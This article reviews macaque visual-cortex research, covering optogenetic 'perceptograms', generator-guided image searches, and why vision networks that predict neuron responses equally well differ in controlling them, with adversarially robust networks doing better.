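When the researchers first introduced the changing pictures, the monkeys often mistook the changes for stimulation. One monkey's false alarm rate rose from 8 to 39.2 per cent, and the other's from 5.2 to 37.6 per cent. They missed real stimulation no more often than before, so the task had not simply become harder. Within a day, both monkeys learned to ignore most changes, and their false alarm rates fell to 8.3 and 6.2 per cent.

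Shahbazi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search with BigGAN, scoring images by false alarms instead of firing rates. They started with five or six pictures and made 400 to 1,000 random variations of each. They used the variations that most often fooled the monkey to produce the next generation, and repeated this until a family of related images caused false alarms in at least 60 per cent of a dozen or more showings. They called the best image in such a family a "perceptogram".

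If s is the extra firing caused by the light, a perceptogram x′ for an original picture x roughly satisfies

S(r(x′)) ≈ S(r(x) + s)

at least as far as the monkey's report can show. The monkey might notice differences between the two sides if the task rewarded it for doing so.

Twelve showings give only a rough estimate, so a family that caused eight false alarms could plausibly have a true rate between 35 and 90 per cent. But unselected images caused false alarms at most about 6 per cent of the time, and at that rate eight or more in 12 would happen by chance less than once in ten million tries. Two other results also make it unlikely that the search's outcome was meaningless. Larger changes did not always cause more false alarms, so the monkeys weren't just reporting anything dramatic. And when the researchers repeated the whole search for one location in each monkey, 24 days apart in one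 and 10 in the other, they got similar images.

The perceptograms depended on the original picture as well as on the site and strength of stimulation. The monkeys were worst at detecting stimulation when the screen was blank, which suggests that stimulation mainly distorted what they were already seeing. This argues against the idea that each site adds its preferred image to the scene. However, the LED arrays could not record neural activity, so Shahbazi and colleagues did not know which images the stimulated neurons preferred. BigGAN also limited which distortions the search could find, just as it limits the images in a search guided by firing. Two years later, Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, still wrote that far less was known about how stimulating these neurons changes perception than about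 how they respond to objects.

### Stimulating a site along its own axis

A more direct test would use a site's tuning to predict how stimulating it changes what the monkey sees. Paolo Papale, Daniela De Luca and Pieter Roelfsema developed images suited to this in a 2024 preprint, *Deep generative networks reveal the tuning of neurons in IT*. Mehrer and colleagues adopted their method and describe its steps. The researchers record responses to 4,000 generated images and fit a linear map from the sites' activity to the generator's latent code. They then pretend that one site had fired more or less, while every other site stayed the same:

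z = z<sub>0</sub> + kσ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>

Here z<sub>0</sub> is the original code, σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of site i's responses, and a<sub>i</sub> is the change in the code that the map associates with that site. Varying k between −5 and 5 gives a sequence of seven images, where one end is associated with low activity at the site and the other with high activity.

The map runs from firing to images, so it estimates which picture goes with extra firing at one site when firing at the other recorded sites doesn't change. Searching for a preferred image instead means looking for the picture that excites the site most, which might excite many others too.

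To choose where to stimulate, Mehrer and colleagues used an artificial network whose units lie on a flat sheet, with similar units close together, as in the cortex. They placed a simulated electrode grid where the network's responses best matched the monkey's. They then modelled the extra activity at distance d from the stimulating electrode as

Δr(d) = min(r<sub>base</sub> + γf, r<sub>max</sub>) × exp(−d/λ)

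where f is the number of electrical pulses per second, γ converts pulses into firing, and λ sets how far the effect spreads. They set the base rate r<sub>base</sub> at 30 spikes per second and the maximum r<sub>max</sub> at 200. The model then predicted which combinations of site and image sequence would shift a monkey's choices most.

In the real task, the monkey saw an image from the sequence and chose which of the two end images matched it better. On some trials it also received stimulation, which should have made it choose the targeted end image more often.

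| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 (P = 0.024 and 0.019) | 0.09 (P = 0.8) |
| Overall shift towards the targeted end | Not significant | Significant (P = 0.043) |

Neither experiment produced both a clear overall shift and good predictions of which sites produce it, and a convincing result would need both. In the first, predicted and actual effects were positively correlated, so sites with larger predicted effects did better than others, but on average the stimulation did not reliably push choices the intended way. In the second, the average shift was significant by a small margin, but the model could not predict where it would be largest. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that fading signals from the implants prevented further tests. They also did not test randomly chosen sites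 and images for comparison, which would show whether the model's guidance helped.

The network predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons only roughly. In the conference version, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report that even the best combinations of network and electrode array accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in responses in one monkey and 19 per cent in the other.

Valibeigi and Pack aim to combine stimulation of V4 with the kind of live search that Ponce's laboratory developed. Neurons in V4 with similar shape preferences form clusters less than a millimetre across. *Toward a V4 visual prosthesis* describes a task in which a macaque judges whether a noisy pattern is circular or radial while the researchers stimulate either one point in a cluster or the stretch between two points around it. If perception depends on the combined activity of the cluster, stimulating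 more of it should shift the monkey's choices further. The researchers have not yet published the results.

Stimulating V4 probably does not evoke a circular or radial pattern, so this task may capture only part of the effect of stimulation. Valibeigi is therefore working with Ponce's laboratory to find better images for each site. One search finds the image that a site responds to most, and another finds the image it responds to least. Blending the two gives a series of pictures for later stimulation experiments, though this work is preliminary.

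If the features a site prefers contribute to what the monkey sees, stimulating the site should make a picture from the middle of the series look more like those at the end that excites the site. The researchers would also need to test the same stimulation on a series made for a different site. If a similar shift appeared there, stimulation could just be making the monkey favour any vivid picture. A shift only on the site's own series would link what excites the site to what the monkey sees.

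## Whether artificial vision networks share the neurons' preferences

When Wang and Ponce ran their two image searches on the units of networks trained to recognise objects, the units did not show PIT's balance between textures and objects. Researchers usually build encoding models on such networks, hoping that the networks' features resemble those the neurons respond to, and accurate predictions seem to confirm the resemblance. In a separate project, Wang and other Harvard researchers used networks to design images meant to set a neuron's firing rate. Networks that predicted firing almost equally well differed greatly in how well they did this.

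### The same searches on artificial units

In a search on an artificial unit, the unit's output replaces the firing rate. Wang and Ponce used convolutional networks (CNNs), vision networks built from layers of small image filters, and picked units with receptive fields at the centre of the image. They ran ten evolutions with each generator on every unit. DeePSim's images activated the units more than BigGAN's in every layer tested, whether the search used an evolutionary algorithm or followed the gradient.

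Each layer's test covered 500 pairs of searches, presumably ten for each of 50 units, and every P value was below 4.7 × 10<sup>−89</sup>. These P values exaggerate the certainty because repeated searches on one unit are not independent. But even if the repeats added no information, the smallest t value would fall from 24.7 to about 7.8, still far beyond chance.

DeePSim's lead in the last layer is the most surprising, because each unit there stands for one kind of object, such as a goldfish, and BigGAN was trained to generate the same ImageNet classes. Wang and Ponce attribute the result to a known bias of vision networks towards texture. The lack of a fixed upper limit on a class unit's output may also matter, since a picture crowded with goldfish-like patches could activate the unit more than one realistic goldfish. Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish unit, for instance, responded far more to a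 generated image than to any photograph. BigGAN's images stay closer to photographs, which probably limits how strongly they activate these units.

The gap between the generators did shrink with depth. In a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny changes to its images, the last two layers tested had smaller gaps than the earlier ones. DeePSim's images also took more rounds to overtake BigGAN's in deeper layers. Both trends resemble the change from V1 to PIT, but PIT sites finished with about the same average firing for both generators, whereas DeePSim still led in the networks' last layers.

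Some of this difference could come from limitations that neurons have and artificial units lack. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, so two searches that approach it will end with similar responses. Noise can also stop a search before it finds the best image its generator can make. V1 and V4 neurons have the same limitations and still favoured DeePSim, so these can't be the whole explanation, but they could make PIT look more evenly balanced than it is. Adding a maximum response and realistic noise to the artificial units would show how much of the difference remains.

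### Why one output per image can't reproduce the shift in PIT

Most vision networks give a single, fixed output for each image, while PIT sites fired more for textures at first and more for objects later. Giving the network's output a realistic time course would not solve the problem. If f(x) is the output for image x, and h(t) is a curve that rises and falls like a neuron's response, the simplest model is

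r(x, t) = f(x) h(t)

An image with a higher f(x) then produces the larger predicted response whenever h(t) is above zero, so an object image cannot overtake a texture image. To reproduce the shift, a network's output must depend on the image in different ways at different times. Recurrent networks, which process the same image over several steps, can do this.

Wang and Ponce suggested that these dynamics might explain why CNNs differ from PIT. The idea is plausible because a CNN passes signals through its layers only once, much like the first wave of activity through the visual cortex, and the earliest PIT firing also favoured textures. If later firing raises PIT's response to objects until it matches the response to textures, a network without that later activity should keep favouring textures. Running both searches on recurrent networks, and scoring their early and late outputs separately,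 would test this.

### Using a network to set a neuron's firing rate

Single units are a harsh test of a network. Even if no unit behaves like a PIT neuron, a weighted sum of many units might, and an encoding model is such a sum. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested encoding models directly by using them to control neurons:

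1. They recorded responses to photographs from face patches in the inferotemporal cortex and fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 of them.
2. They checked how well each model predicted responses to photographs that had played no part in the fitting.
3. They took ten new "seed" photographs and altered each one in 11 steps, so that the model predicted firing rates from below to above the response to the original.
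4. They showed the altered pictures to the same monkey the next day and compared the actual firing rates with the predictions.

They altered the photographs with a method called feature accentuation, which follows the encoding model's gradient towards a target rate t instead of the highest possible rate. In simplified form, the program repeats

x<sub>new</sub> = x + η(t − p(x))∇p(x)

where η is again the step size. The change reverses direction if the predicted rate p(x) is above the target. No image generator is involved, so BigGAN's habit of drawing objects can't influence the result, although each picture still depends heavily on its seed.

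Controlling a site's firing is a harder test of a model than predicting it, because features often occur together in photographs. A model of a face-selective site might predict its firing fairly well from hair and fur, since pictures of people and animals often contain these along with faces. That correlation no longer helps when the program adds fur without a face. The site's firing will then follow the prediction only if the model relies on features the site also responds to.

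### Training a network to resist tiny changes

Prince and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one that had undergone adversarial training. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a vision network mistake one object for another, and adversarial training addresses this weakness.

An ordinary network learns by adjusting its connections θ to reduce its average error L on labelled photographs. Adversarial training uses the worst nearby version of each photograph instead:

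min<sub>θ</sub> E[max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. The program first searches for the small change that increases the error most, then trains the network to give the original label anyway. A network trained this way can't depend much on faint patterns, because δ would disrupt them.

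Such networks are usually called "robust", but their robustness is relative. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four high-performing robust networks trained with changes of up to 4 steps, on a scale of 255, to each colour value. The best network labelled 79.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3 per cent after a strong attack of the same size.

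### Similar predictions, unequal control

The two versions of ResNet-50 predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Prince and colleagues measured control over firing rates by correlating the 11 predicted rates with the actual ones for each seed photograph, then averaging over the ten seeds. They did this for the five most reliable sites in each of two monkeys.

| Mean correlation between predicted and actual firing (± standard deviation across sites) | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
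|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

In the first monkey, a straight-line relationship accounts for roughly 73 per cent of the variation for the robust network and 22 per cent for the standard one (the squares of their correlations). The gap is large compared with the variation between sites, and it is similar in both animals. But ten sites chosen for their reliability are a small and favourable sample, and all were in face patches, which may suit some networks better than others.

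The altered pictures suggest what went wrong. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how the robust network strengthened whole contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard one mostly changed textures such as fur. This is a judgement by eye, so it is more a hypothesis about the cause than a measurement of it.

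For a second test, the researchers made "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Features that both models use in the same way can't cause such a disagreement, so the images isolate the features on which the models differ. According to Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, neurons fired more for images where the robust model predicted strong firing and less for those where the standard model did. The standard model was therefore wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. Wang concludes that both models share the features needed to predict responses to photographs, but that the features unique to the standard model are more often spurious.

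In the same talk, Wang describes fitting the models with lasso as well as ridge regression. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. Prediction scores were again similar, so the near-tie was not limited to one fitting method.

### Five monkeys and ten networks

The 2025 comparison's results might have been specific to ResNet-50 or to face patches. By November of that year, the team had extended the comparison to five macaques and ten networks, as the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* abstract describes. The recordings came from V3, V4 or the anterior inferotemporal cortex, and the networks included AlexNet, versions of ResNet and vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into pieces and relates them to one another, instead of using layers of small filters. The researchers fitted the models overnight, using the layer of each network that best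 predicted each recording channel.

All the networks except AlexNet had similar prediction scores. Pictures made with adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and the vision transformer consistently changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. These pictures looked more "shape-like", while those from the other networks looked more "texture-like". Adversarial training had this advantage in two very different network designs, so the advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design.

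Prince, Wang and six colleagues described the project in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, published on 29 October 2026. They note that hundreds of models predict visual responses equally well, but report that leading models performed differently when they had to produce images that control firing precisely. The 11 target rates extended far beyond the neurons' native response range. Reznik and colleagues cite the team's 2026 paper as evidence that adversarially trained networks control neurons better than other networks.

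Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, list three findings from the larger study:

- Strong prediction did not guarantee control.
- Models that failed at control tended to add fine, rapidly alternating detail, which had less effect on neurons.
- Some models that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which of the other models' images would work.

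The last finding rules out the simplest explanation, that the failed models knew nothing useful about the neurons.

Work from another laboratory also supports the general approach. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made small changes to what macaques saw and reported that the activity of populations of inferotemporal neurons agreed quantitatively with their predictions. Reznik and colleagues list this among the studies in which images designed with robust networks had the intended kind of effect on the brain.

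### How a good predictor can fail at control

Wang and colleagues explain the findings with a simplified regression model. The predicted response to an image with features x is the weighted sum w · x, and its accuracy depends on how much each feature varies across photographs. To control a neuron, however, the program changes the image's features in the direction of w. A large error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies therefore has little effect on prediction but greatly impairs control.

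An invented neuron with two features shows the size of the effect. Suppose that coarse structure (feature 1) has a variance of 1 across photographs and fine detail (feature 2) has a variance of 0.0001. The neuron responds only to coarse structure, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression gives (1, 5). The prediction error is then 5x<sub>2</sub>, and the share of the neuron's variation that the model predicts correctly is

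1 − (5<sup>2</sup> × 0.0001)/1 = 0.9975

or 99.75 per cent. Now the program tries to raise firing by moving the image a small step along the fitted weights, from x to x + ηw:

predicted change = η(1 × 1 + 5 × 5) = 26η

actual change = η(1 × 1 + 0 × 5) = η

The neuron's firing changes by 1/26 of the predicted amount, or about 4 per cent. With η = 0.1, feature 2 moves by 0.5, or 50 times its standard deviation. The new picture contains far more fine detail than any photograph used to fit the model, and the neuron responds to almost none of what has changed.

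The same model can nevertheless judge another model's images correctly:

| Change in (feature 1, feature 2) | Change predicted by the fitted model | Neuron's actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5), along the fitted weights | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0), along the true weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A better model would make images like the one in the second row, where the faulty weight has no effect because feature 2 stays the same. This reproduces the puzzling finding that a model whose own images fail can still predict which of the other models' images will work.

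Such a bad weight is easy to get. For uncorrelated features and a regression without a penalty, the typical error in a weight is about

σ/√(nv)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the responses, n is the number of photographs and v is the feature's variance. With 800 photographs and σ = 1, the error is about 0.035 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2. A fitted weight of 5 for a feature that the neuron ignores would therefore be unremarkable.

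The penalty in ridge regression should help. In this example, a penalty of λ = 1 would shrink the weight of 5 to about 0.4 and leave the first weight almost unchanged. But prediction accuracy would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, which noise in real recordings could easily hide, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ. Real models also have thousands of features, and one penalty has to work for all of them.

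The theory fits the fine detail that unsuccessful models added to their pictures. It may also explain why adversarial training helps, since the regression has less chance to rely on faint patterns when the network responds less to them. However, the theory treats the features as directly adjustable, whereas the program in the experiments changed pixels, which affected the features through the layers of the network. Wang and colleagues also use the theory to predict how the number of images, the number of features and the amount of noise determine which weights the regression gets wrong. Fitting models to smaller and larger sets of photographs, and then testing their control, would check this directly.

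The example also shows a weakness in the control scores. A correlation measures whether firing rises in step with the prediction, not whether it reaches the predicted rate. Suppose a model predicts 11 rates from 0 to 100 spikes per second, and the measured averages have noise with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation will typically be about 0.24 if firing changes by 1/26 of the predicted amount, and about 0.85 if it changes by a quarter of that amount. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has found a direction that affects the neuron's firing, but the neuron may still fire well short of the target rates.

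### Faint changes that upset a model

Researchers can look for unreliable weights without an animal by testing how easily a model's predictions change. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, did this for encoding models of human brain scans. They used 14 networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to predict responses in regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes. For each image x, they looked for the small change that would shift the prediction p most:

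s = max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> |p(x) − p(x + δ)|

For a weighted sum, this sensitivity is ε times the length of w. In the two-feature example, it is about 5.1ε for the fitted model and ε for the true neuron, so unusually high sensitivity can be a sign of bad weights.

The models had almost the same prediction scores but differed greatly in their sensitivity to small image changes. In standard models, changes too faint for people to see could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range, while shuffled versions of the same changes had little or no effect. The predictions of robust models changed much less. A change that affected one standard model often failed to affect another, which suggests that its effect depended on peculiarities of the individual network. Changes designed with robust models transferred better to other models and altered the images in more meaningful ways.

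McNeal and Ratan Murty tested only the models' predictions. They describe the brain's response to the altered images as unknown, but assume that a change nobody can see should leave it nearly the same. That assumption is reasonable, but only new scans could confirm it. The monkey experiments are stronger evidence because they include the neurons' actual responses.

### Where robust networks still differ from vision

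Robust networks give better control of neurons, but they still differ from the visual system. In Wang and Ponce's paired searches, the robust ResNet-50's units favoured DeePSim in every layer tested. This is consistent with the control results, because an encoding model can combine units to match a neuron more closely than any single unit does. Running the DeePSim and BigGAN searches on encoding models fitted to PIT sites would show whether combining units also reproduces PIT's balance between textures and objects.

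Robust networks also differ from people in how they categorise images. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN and CMA-ES, the same kinds of tools as in the monkey experiments, to make 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently placed in different categories. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for a sample of the pictures.

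The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on their own pictures. The average had to be 50 per cent, whether or not the networks were guessing, because the two networks in a pair always disagreed and people had to choose one of their answers. The informative result is that no network did clearly better than the others. People were far from guessing, because the majority view of other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86 per cent of the time. So for most pictures, one of the two networks was confidently wrong by human standards.

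Seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer measure. On average, they agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs, because these pictures were designed to confuse robust networks. It still shows that resistance to tiny changes in a picture isn't enough to make a network use the same categories as people.

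### What prediction scores leave out

Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks partly by how well they predict recorded brain responses. Prince and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of models came within 0.1 of one another in their correlation with responses in higher visual cortex, despite major differences in design and training. A high score is evidence that a network contains information about what drives the neurons, but the control experiments show that it is poor evidence about which features the neurons use, and that a small difference in score is a weak reason to prefer one network to another.

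Wang and Ponce recommend adding more causal and local tests to such benchmarks. This would take more work, because a benchmark can score any new network on stored recordings, while a control test requires new images from each network and a new session with an animal. Storing the responses to one set of altered pictures would not fully replace these sessions, because a network that fails with its own images may still predict responses to other networks' images.

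Some useful tests need only human volunteers. *Model-optimized stimuli* (Broderick and Feather, 2025) summarises a symposium in which Jenelle Feather described "model metamers", synthetic images that produce the same activity in one stage of a network as a natural image. Metamers from the late stages of leading networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. Metamers test image changes that don't affect a model's responses, while feature accentuation tests changes that affect them strongly. A network can fail either test and still predict responses to photographs well.

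These limits matter most for "digital twins" like those that Lad and colleagues tested in place of V1 and V4 neurons. Martin Schrimpf, lead author of the first Brain-Score paper, is working towards a digital twin of the brain, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* (2025). The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November that neuroscientists disagreed about whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

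Better fitting data might reduce the problem. At the symposium, Wang and Ponce reported that randomly chosen photographs often fail to cover a neuron's full range of firing, particularly in higher visual areas, and that images from a neuron-guided search extend the range covered. Generated images could also vary features that hardly change in photographs. In the two-feature example, raising the variance of feature 2 from 0.0001 to 0.01 would cut the typical error in its weight from 3.5 to 0.35. But Wang and Ponce also found that images from more realistic generators could lead a model to attribute more complex features to a neuron than it responds to, while simpler generators led to simpler explanations.
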